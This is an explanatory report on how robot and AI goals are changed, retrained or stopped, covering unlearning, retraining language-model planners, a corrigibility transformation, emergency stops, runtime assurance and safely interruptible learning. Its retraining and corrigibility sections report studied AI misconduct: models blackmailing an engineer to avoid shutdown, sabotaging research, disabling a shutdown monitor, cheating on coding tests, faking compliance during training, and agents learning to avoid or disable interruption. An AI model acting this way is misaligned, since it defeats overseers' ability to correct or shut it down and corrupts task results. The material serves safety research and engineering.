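Unlearning also does not determine what the robot will do instead, because almost any output other than the old one satisfies the two forgetting terms. A drone that had unlearned flying over roofs might follow the river or the motorway, or it might hover. The engineers would have to train it separately to follow the river, with new recordings or a new reward.

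Some researchers adjust the network's activations at every step while it runs, without changing its parameters. This is closer to an override than to retraining, because the effect ends when the adjusting program stops. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead puts the correction into the parameters, where it persists without such a program.

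Engineers can blend two policies by combining their networks' parameters. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) found that blending a general policy with a fine-tuned version of itself preserved the general policy's performance on earlier tasks. But *MergeVLA* (2025) found that using standard methods to blend policies fine-tuned separately for different tasks almost never produced a policy that succeeded at any task. One reason it gives is that fine-tuning spreads information about a single task through the whole network. If a goal instead occupied one place in the network, engineers could perhaps transfer it from one policy to another.

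### Skills that disappear and come back

Suppose the delivery company fine-tunes its drone only on river flights. The closest evidence on what would happen to its garden landings comes from robot arms. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), researchers trained π0 on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks one after another. When they used only recordings of the current task, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 70 percentage points. Penalising changes to parameters that mattered to earlier tasks reduced the drop only to about 61 points. Mixing in 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about a fifth of the original data, eliminated the drop. With only 2 per cent of the data, the drop was between 10 and 20 points across the LIBERO suites.

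The company should therefore mix recordings of garden landings into the river training. But it has to know which skills it wants to keep, and it needs recordings that show those skills without the old goal. If every recorded landing begins with a flight over roofs, the recordings that preserve the landing skill will also teach the drone to fly over roofs.

π0 had kept most of the skills it seemed to have lost. The researchers took its vision and language part as it was after training on the next task, then trained the policy on the old task again. It regained its best success rate in 6 to 11 per cent of the training steps it had needed the first time. A small network without pretraining needed between 33 and 187 per cent. Some of π0's speed could come from general practice, since it had trained on one more task of the same kind. But the small network had the same practice, and it was slower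 the second time in three of the four suites.

This is useful for garden landings but a problem for the tendency to fly over roofs, which may also remain in the parameters after it has disappeared from the drone's behaviour. The tendency won't return by itself, because the parameters stay fixed until somebody changes them. But if the company later fine-tunes the drone for a new city, using recordings in which pilots fly over houses, a few hundred training steps might restore it, even though removing it took thousands.

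A test can also exaggerate how much ability a model loses in retraining. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested how well a vision-language model could tell whether an object was in a picture. Its score dropped from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent after training on robot movements alone, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent the decline. But the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, and is weak evidence of how well it could still recognise objects.

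Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used it to train VLAs on a sequence of tasks and found little forgetting, even without stored samples. The result depended on several conditions, including a large pretrained model, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of them. They attribute the result to reinforcement learning keeping the policy closer to its starting point. If so, it might also preserve more of an unwanted goal, but nobody has tested that on a robot.

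### Retraining the planner

Developers have studied retraining most closely in language models like those used as planners. The tests below involved only text and no robot.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaged a competitor's research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

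Training on another set of transcripts had the same effect with 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million. In these transcripts, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so none of them showed an AI under threat. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act).

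Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate on the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect. An engineer who tests a retrained robot only on the scenes used to retrain it could similarly miss misbehavior in other situations.

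Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behaviour in the dilemmas. It cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less hopeful about the same company's models. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.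 The findings are compatible because each of the ten failures already had a public benchmark, so the agents could measure their progress, while a model's character affects its behaviour in situations that nobody has listed. Flying over roofs is the easier kind of problem, since the company can measure it on every flight.

The effect of retraining also depends on what the network learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models came to hold different values. An engineer who knows what is in the new training data therefore can't be sure which goal it will produce. A capable model might also comply during training only to keep its existing goal, in which case its behaviour during training would be little evidence of its goal.

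### Whether the original training pulls a model back

In 2024 Ji and colleagues argued that language models tend to revert after alignment training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their reasoning, which treats training as data compression. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment training, so it influences the model much more. Ji and colleagues predicted that models would resist alignment at first and later revert, and that the most thoroughly aligned models would revert fastest. In their experiments, models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

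*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained on positive film reviews, then trained in the opposite direction until its behaviour scored the same as it had originally. If the model had returned to its pretrained state, it should have given the reviews no higher probability than the original model did. In one run, the probability it gave each token of the reviews was about 11 per cent higher than the original model's when the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and 13 per cent higher when it had lasted 1,024. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this on its own. Each round of training seems to leave a trace, as the first round on a task did in π0, so a reversed correction is easier to apply again.

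Kutasov and colleagues found a kind of reversion that depends on the situation. They think Claude reverted to what it had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about AIs, wherever its safety training had gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Where the training did apply, further reinforcement learning strengthened the improvement. So a retrained planner is most likely to relapse in unfamiliar situations or after someone trains it the other way, and it doesn't relapse just because time passes.

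### Constructing a goal that accepts updates

All this assumes that the machine lets the engineers retrain it. By the finality argument, a machine that plans ahead might resist retraining to keep its goal. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that removes the incentive to resist. Corrigibility is the disposition to let the operator correct the machine or shut it down.

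Suppose that the original goal is a reward function with a discount factor, and that $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues as well as possible. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. The new reward is

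$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

The agent receives the value the action would have had if it had refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. It also sets its discount factor to zero, so it maximizes only the reward for its present choice. It can still act with foresight because $Q$ already includes the long-term consequences.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target in a grid. A tile on the direct path usually sends a shutdown signal, and a button off to one side disables the signal. The table uses figures from one of his experiments: a reward of 32, a discount factor of 0.95, a 90 per cent chance of a signal and a bonus of 8. The path lengths are invented, with the reward delayed by 5 steps on the direct path and 9 on the detour. Each route counts as a single action.

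| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Button first, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Button first, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

With the original goal, the agent does best by taking the direct path and refusing to shut down. Forbidding refusal makes matters worse, because the agent then goes to disable the signal, which scores 20.2, compared with 2.5 for leaving it active. Rewarding the original agent whenever it shuts down on request can also backfire, since it may loop back over the tile until a signal comes. Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if asked. It gains nothing by taking the detour or provoking a signal, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a signal arrives.

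Hudson trained agents 64 times with each of several methods. When the designated signal was active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in two versions of the grid, about as often as the signal came. No other method reached 10 per cent. Agents that could not refuse pushed the button that disabled the designated signal in 62.5 and 79.7 per cent of runs, as expected from the table.

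The theorem behind the method assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing. People must also set up the update channel so that blocking it always leaves the agent worse off. Nobody can calculate $Q$ for a real robot, so a second network has to estimate it.

A larger assumption is that the machine ends up with the transformed goal. The formula defines a reward function, and the CoinRun agent showed that a policy can train on a correct reward function and learn something else. Hudson argues that training would still favour accepting updates, because acceptance always earns more reward than refusal, but he does not claim certainty about what a network will learn. His experiment with language models doesn't settle this, because he only described the transformed goal in the prompt, which makes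 it a command in this report's terms. The command worked well. Three models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time without the transformed goal and 1 per cent of the time with it.

They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. The transformation makes the agent willing to have its original goal changed, but does not make that goal any better or worse. The engineers must then find a change that works, using the methods described above and facing the same risks.

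### Breeding foxes for tameness

Animal breeders have changed what a species wants, though they have no parameters to edit. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. His team did not train the foxes but tested how each one reacted when a person approached and tried to touch it. Only the tamest were allowed to breed, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. By the sixth generation, a few cubs whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work, reported in 1999 that such cubs made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after about forty years.

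These foxes sought human contact without being rewarded for it, which is better evidence of a new goal than anything achieved with electrodes. But the change appeared only across generations, not within any fox's lifetime. The breeders may also have strengthened an existing tendency, because the founding animals came from stock that people had farmed for decades.

Belyaev's fox breeding resembles machine training more than teaching a dog. The breeders scored behaviour and bred the foxes that scored well, without knowing which genes were responsible. Some foxes also had floppy ears or patches of white fur, which the breeders had not selected for, although critics have pointed out that some of these traits existed on the farms beforehand. Retraining a network brings unrequested changes for a similar reason, since the score covers only part of what the animal or the network does.

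### Robots and animals compared

Engineers can read and set every parameter in a VLA, which neuroscientists can't do with every connection in a mouse's brain. But this access doesn't help much unless the engineer knows where the goal is, and a goal can be easier to locate in an animal, as with the hunger cells in mice. No one has found a similar switch for a VLA's preference for straight lines, and there may not be one, because the VLA could learn to fly without keeping that preference separate from the skill of flying.

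Copying is the best candidate for a difference in kind between robots and animals. A copied policy has the same learned goal as the original, so a robot's operator can undo a failed change by restoring an earlier copy. In practice a dog's owner can't do this, since even a clone would have the dog's genes but none of its learning. If Jaeger is right that an organism's goals are inseparable from the body that maintains itself, no recording could restore an animal to last week's goals. If a sufficiently complete record of its brain could do so, the difference is only that we can't access the information we would need, and nobody is close to making such a record.

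The number of trials also depends on access. Belyaev's team had to wait a year for each generation, while a simulator can run thousands of flights in a year. But no one can check the results of breeding or retraining in every situation. A fox that is friendly at the cage door may behave differently in a forest, and a drone that follows the river in a simulator may not follow it in fog.

Animals and robots differ more in how they relapse. The Brelands' pigs drifted back to rooting while their training continued unchanged, and a habituated animal can recover its response after a rest. A robot policy with fixed parameters does neither, and its old behaviour returns only if someone retrains it, rounds its parameters or puts it in a situation that the correction didn't cover. Because this advantage comes from freezing the parameters, a robot partly loses it if it keeps learning at work or, like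 the robot in *PEPA*, rewrites its own goals.

Animals and robots differ less than one might expect in how they resist a change of goal. An animal has hunger and fear before any trainer arrives, whereas engineers choose a robot's reward from the beginning and can try to build in acceptance of updates, as Hudson does. Belyaev similarly bred foxes to accept people before anyone gave them a task. He needed many generations because he had to work with the variation his foxes happened to have. Engineers can write the reward they want in an afternoon, but like him they have to judge from behaviour whether the robot's goal has changed to match it.

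## Stopping a robot from outside its policy

Retraining a policy takes hours or days, and its engineers can't be sure of the result. An operator whose robot is about to hit someone may have only a second, and needs the robot to stop regardless of its goal. Emergency stops, brakes and backup controllers don't depend on the policy to interpret them, as a spoken "stop" does. But a switch that only cuts power can't balance a humanoid or land a drone, so some machines need working software to stop safely.

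### Cutting power and braking under power

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop halts the robot while the motors still have power, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the robot in the same way but leaves the power on.

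Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, because nothing steers the machine while it comes to rest. Robot arms usually have brakes that springs close when the power fails, so the joints stop quickly, but the hand may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path, but it needs the motor electronics to work for another fraction of a second, which is risky if faulty electronics caused the stop.

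An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manual, quotes the standard's requirement that the stop "override all other functions and operations in all modes". Robot arms often also have a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when somebody steps too close. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes dedicated safety inputs for both kinds of stop, so the signal doesn't have to pass through the program that chooses the robot's movements.

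An emergency stop does nothing until a person notices the danger and reaches the button. Partly for this reason, engineers treat it as a backup to fences, speed limits and sensors. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* uses the official term, "complementary protective measure", and explains that the button is not a primary means of reducing risk.

The table applies the three categories to different bodies. The drone column only borrows them, since drones follow aviation rules.

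| | Arm bolted to the floor | Two-legged robot | Four-rotor drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: power off at once | brakes hold the joints | falls over | falls out of the sky |
| Category 1: halt, then power off | stops on its path, then brakes | kneels or sits, then switches off | lands, then stops its motors |
| Category 2: halt, power stays on | holds still | stands and keeps balancing | hovers until the battery runs low |

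### Where a stopped robot can stay

Cutting power to a robot arm doesn't always make it safe. If the arm is holding a sheet of glass with suction cups, the glass may fall when the pump stops, whereas a spring-closed gripper will keep its load. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses on holding position and on losing power, as well as on emergency, protective and normal stops. Another clause covers moving the robot without drive power, which rescuers would need to do if an arm stopped on top of someone.

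That standard assumes that a robot can stay upright without active control. The international standards body ISO is writing another, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers legged robots and wheeled ones that balance, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes household robots and anything airborne. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

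A standing humanoid falls very soon after its power fails. If a weight balanced 0.9 metres above a pivot leans by 2 degrees, it will lean by 30 degrees about a second later. A humanoid with slack knees will fall faster. To stay upright, a humanoid must keep measuring and correcting its posture. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, call for at least 200 readings of the body's state a second and a new calculation of whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. The newspaper Beijing Daily (2026), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, quotes one of the drafters as saying that a humanoid can barely move with fewer than 200 readings a second.

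A humanoid is running a lot of software even when it is standing still for its operator. On many humanoids, the program that keeps the robot balanced is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so an operator who wants the robot to stop without falling has to rely on that network for at least a few more seconds. Designers can shorten that time by having the robot lower itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid in September 2026 that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so its operator can probably cut the power with much less risk.

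However, legged robots don't always need power to stand. A Californian company, Satyress, is developing a four-legged rescue machine with chainsaws. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports the company's statement that brakes and locking pins immobilise the machine if a system fails, and that bystanders can stop it by piercing its air tanks. The machine isn't meant to be autonomous, and the description comes from its maker's marketing. The principle is sound, though, because a four-legged robot whose joints lock when it loses power can stay standing if its feet are well placed.

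The safe state also depends on what the robot is doing when it is stopped. An arm that halts while pouring molten metal leaves the ladle tilted, and a drone that lands immediately may land on a motorway. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to exit every action, then test it by withdrawing the robot's permission at random points and comparing what it does with the plan. Random timing matters because stopping the robot only between tasks won't reveal problems that occur mid-task, such as the tilted ladle.

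### How far a drone flies after the signal

Suppose that the delivery drone is flying at 20 metres a second when the dispatcher presses pause. The signal takes 0.3 seconds to have any effect, and the drone then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and braking rate $a$, it covers

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.3 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 6 + 40 = 46$$

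metres before it stops, 4.3 seconds after the dispatcher pressed the button. No stop circuit can shorten the 40 metres, which depend only on the drone's speed and on how hard its rotors can brake.

A better radio link that cut the delay to 0.1 seconds would shorten the stopping distance by 4 metres. Flying at 10 metres a second would shorten it by 33 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The company can also calculate a speed limit from the distance available. If the drone's own sensors detect power cables only 15 metres ahead, then with the original delay it must fly no faster than about 10.8 metres a second to stop in time.

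With a six-second lag, the longest the ground robot described earlier could handle, the drone would fly 120 metres before it began to brake.

The kill switch does not stop the drone any sooner. If the dispatcher cuts the motors at a height of 60 metres, then without air resistance the drone would fall for about 3.5 seconds, travel another 70 metres forwards and hit the ground at roughly 40 metres a second. Air resistance would shorten the forward distance, but the drone could still come down beyond the point where braking would have stopped it.

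The same formula applies to robots on the ground. ISO 10218-1 includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and the Chinese standards suggest a limit of 0.5 metres a second for humanoids near people. At that speed, a robot travels 15 centimetres during a 0.3-second delay.

### A simple controller that takes over from a learned one

An outside system can also steer the robot to safety instead of just halting it. In *runtime assurance*, a program monitors what the learned controller is about to do and switches the robot to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. Engineers want this as well as testing because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, no amount of work before deployment can guarantee that the machine will behave only as they anticipated. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which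 *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha and to later work on aircraft and spacecraft.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built one for a wheeled robot of the kind that might deliver parcels along a pavement. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Twenty times a second, the following happens:

1. The learned controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
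2. A decision module predicts where the robot would be a moment later if it moved that way.
3. The module checks whether a backup controller could return the robot to the path from there without ever breaking the 1-metre limit. This is quick because a computer has worked out the recoverable positions in advance, for each range of bends in the path.
4. If a backup passes, the proposed movement goes to the motors and the module stores the name of that backup.
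5. If no backup passes, the stored one takes over.
6. While it drives, the module may hand over to a faster backup, once that one could also complete the recovery.
7. When the robot is close to the path and pointing along it, the learned controller gets control back.

The fifth step is safe because in the fourth step, one cycle earlier, the module confirmed that the stored backup could recover from the position the robot has now reached. If the module waited until the robot had left the safe region, there might be no backup that could bring it back.

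In symbols, let $x$ stand for the robot's distance from the path together with its error in heading. Let $A$ be the set of values from which a backup can recover. The module accepts a proposed movement $u$ if

$$\hat{x}(x,u,T) \in A,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted value of $x$ after $T$ seconds. It returns control when

$$x^{\top} P x \le \alpha c.$$

This describes an ellipse around perfect tracking. The ellipse's shape $P$ and size $c$ come from the proof. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the ellipse so that the robot doesn't switch back and forth between controllers at the edge.

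To test the scheme, Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering of the controller in charge. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. On the real robot, looking one step ahead failed in every set-up, and in one the robot ended up 11.4 metres away. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within the limit in most set-ups, and fifteen steps did so in all of them, with a largest error below 0.7 metres over 70 takeovers.

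The proof holds for a robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond instantly. The longer look-ahead is a safety margin that the researchers found by trial, and 70 takeovers without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent. Looking further ahead also makes the module intervene earlier, which leaves the learned controller less room to act. With a look-ahead of twelve steps, a neural network trained by behaviour cloning still drove an urban test track three times, with an average of one takeover per run and none longer than about a second.

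The module enforces only the limits that engineers have written down. This robot's limit concerned its distance from the path, so the module would have let it drive into a pram standing on the path. A limit about prams needs a pram detector, which is usually another neural network. Comparing three copies of one policy would not catch a mistake that all three make. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems can share design faults, and uses different algorithms or sensors to make this less likely.

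Jäger and colleagues also considered two alternatives to a clean switch. A *safety filter* alters each unsafe movement as little as possible, but near the limit it can turn on and off rapidly, which jerks the machine and wears out its motors. *Blending* mixes the two controllers' outputs in proportions that shift as danger approaches, but the outputs can cancel out. If one controller steers left round a lamp post and the other steers right, the average steers the robot straight into it.

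An operator's stop button can use the same arrangement, switching control to a backup that makes the machine kneel or land instead of cutting the power. This suits a humanoid or a drone much better than a category 0 stop, but the operator then relies on the backup, its sensors and its power supply.

### When the radio link fails

The pause button on a drone works only while the radio link is up, so the company has to decide in advance what the drone will do when the link drops. Returning home is a common choice, but it requires a clear route, enough battery and a known position, and a jammer that blocks the radio may also block satellite navigation. Landing at once requires only suitable ground underneath. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Carrying on with the delivery can be the safest option if the drone has only flown behind a hill, or if turning back would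 take it over a crowded town.

To choose among these options, the company must decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal. If the drone needs a steady signal to keep flying, anyone with a jammer can bring the fleet down. If it flies until it receives a stop signal, a jammer can block that signal instead. Better software won't remove this choice, because the drone can't distinguish a dispatcher who has sent nothing from one whose stop signal isn't getting through.

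Designers who expect jamming, above all in war, want a drone that can finish its job without a link to its operator. But the better a drone does this, the less the operator can do if the mission turns out to be a mistake. The jammer cuts the operator off, and the drone's autonomy determines how long this matters. A drone that lands when the link fails is out of reach for about a minute. One that carries on with 20 minutes of battery at 15 metres a second can fly 18 kilometres with nobody able to recall it.

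Some ways of resisting jamming keep the operator in control. In the war in Ukraine, some drones unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, which a jammer can't block, so the pilot keeps control until the cable breaks. A second radio on a different frequency also helps, though less completely. Where no link will survive, the company can set a boundary and a time limit before take-off and have the autopilot enforce them whatever the policy does. These limits can't reflect anything the dispatcher learns later, such as a street festival on the route.

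### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car usually has a working link to its company, but the staff at the other end may not be able to drive it. Remote driving would be a full override, but it has to cope with delay. At 65 miles an hour, about 29 metres a second, a car travels nearly 9 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Under *remote assistance*, a person responds to a request from the car or suggests a route, and the car's own software does the driving. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has described its arrangement this way. The advice is therefore closer to a command than to an override.

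In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer objects to calling robotaxis autonomous because of all the people working behind the scenes. That is a fair point about how companies present the service, but two incidents in California suggest that these people can't always prevent a mistake.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions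 or injuries. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Assistance on request can help a car whose software has detected a problem. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it won't request help, and someone could intervene only if they were watching that car at that moment. The officers running the traffic break had even less control over the car. They were in effect giving it a command through its cameras, which worked only if the software interpreted a row of patrol cars correctly.

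*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) explains that the department imposed the ban by changing the company's permit. The company then kept its cars off the freeways, so the ban didn't depend on what any car understood. It was the most dependable of the three stops, but it came six days after the cars had entered the closure.

Waymo's safety record doesn't settle whether the ban was justified. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But construction closures and traffic breaks make up a tiny part of those miles, so the cars could handle them badly without changing the average much.

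### What happens after the restart

The November halt was the second of 2026. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. According to the department, Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. The first pause kept driverless rides off the freeways while it lasted, but it couldn't change how the software treats a closed lane, and the corrections evidently didn't change that enough.

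An outside stop ends the motion but does not change the policy's parameters. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on restart interlocks, which prevent a machine from starting again just because someone has released the stop button. The interlock gives the operator time to move the robot, change its instruction or send it back for retraining. If the operator does none of these, the policy will receive much the same input and probably produce much the same motion. A robot that learns while it works is a partial exception, because the stop may become part of its training.

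Whether an unchanged policy is a problem after a pause depends on why the operator stopped the robot. When the dispatcher pauses the drone for a rescue helicopter, the company wants the drone to resume its delivery unchanged once the helicopter has left. But if the operator stopped the robot because of something its policy tends to do, the robot will still tend to do it after the pause.

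## Training a robot so that interruptions do not change its goal

When a robot learns while it works, an operator who only wants to stop it for a moment may change its goal by accident. Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. An attempt to carry a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even when it is dry.

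The operator meant only to override the robot, but the overrides gradually overwrote its learned goal because the training procedure treated them as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that an operator could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They called this property *safe interruptibility*.

### Interruptions as the robot's own actions

In the warehouse example, a person picks up the robot outside and carries it indoors. The learning algorithm treats this as part of how the yard works. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption temporarily replace the robot's policy, so that the robot drives itself indoors. The training data then looks as if the robot had chosen to go in.

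Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- $I(h)$, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether to interrupt, given the history $h$ of what the robot has observed and done. It might be 1 when the operator's signal has arrived or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- $\theta_t$ is the probability that an interruption takes effect at step $t$ once $I$ calls for it.
- $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that the robot follows instead, such as braking or backing away from the edge.

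If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy, the interrupted policy chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

The probability $\theta_t$ is a setting inside the robot that determines how often a button press works, not the chance that somebody presses the button.

A learner is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which, with probability 1,

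$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr]=0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, including all the interruptions. $V^*$ is the discounted reward that the best possible policy would earn from then on if nobody interrupted again, and $V^\pi$ is what the robot's policy would earn under the same condition. So however often the operator has stopped the robot, it eventually acts as though nobody will stop it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

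### Why an ordinary learner avoids interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states, here called the hall and the yard. In the hall, the robot can stay and sort boxes for a reward of 0.9, or go to the yard for a reward of 1. In the yard it earns another 1, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the one before.

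Without interruptions, going out is worth $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and always sorting is worth $0.9\times 2=1.8$. If half of the robot's actions in the yard are forced, going out is worth less than

$$1+0.5\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0)+\frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5}=1.75.$$

This upper limit is generous, because it assumes that nobody interrupts the robot after its first visit to the yard, but sorting is now better even so. A learner that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore stays in the hall, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted policy, and this gap never closes. For other values of $\theta$ the limit is $2-\theta/2$, so any probability above 0.4 is enough to keep the robot indoors.

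### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Each keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, the program moves the entry for the latest action towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. Q-learning uses

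$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\bigr].$$

Only the last term differs. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the robot actually takes next, which may be one the operator forced on it.

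Suppose the robot goes into the yard and the operator interrupts it. Q-learning records that the forced action earned nothing, but this doesn't reduce the value of going into the yard, because Q-learning calculates that value from the better action available there. In Sarsa, the interruption does reduce the value. The table shows where the estimates settle if interruptions take effect half the time and both actions in the yard lead back to the hall.

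| Method | Sorting in the hall | Going to the yard | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2.0 | to go out |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | 1.7 | to stay in |

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the robot follows another. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of what the robot is doing, including the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible under the same conditions. Their version, Safe Sarsa, replaces $a_{\text{next}}$ in the update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, which is what the robot might have done if nobody had interrupted.

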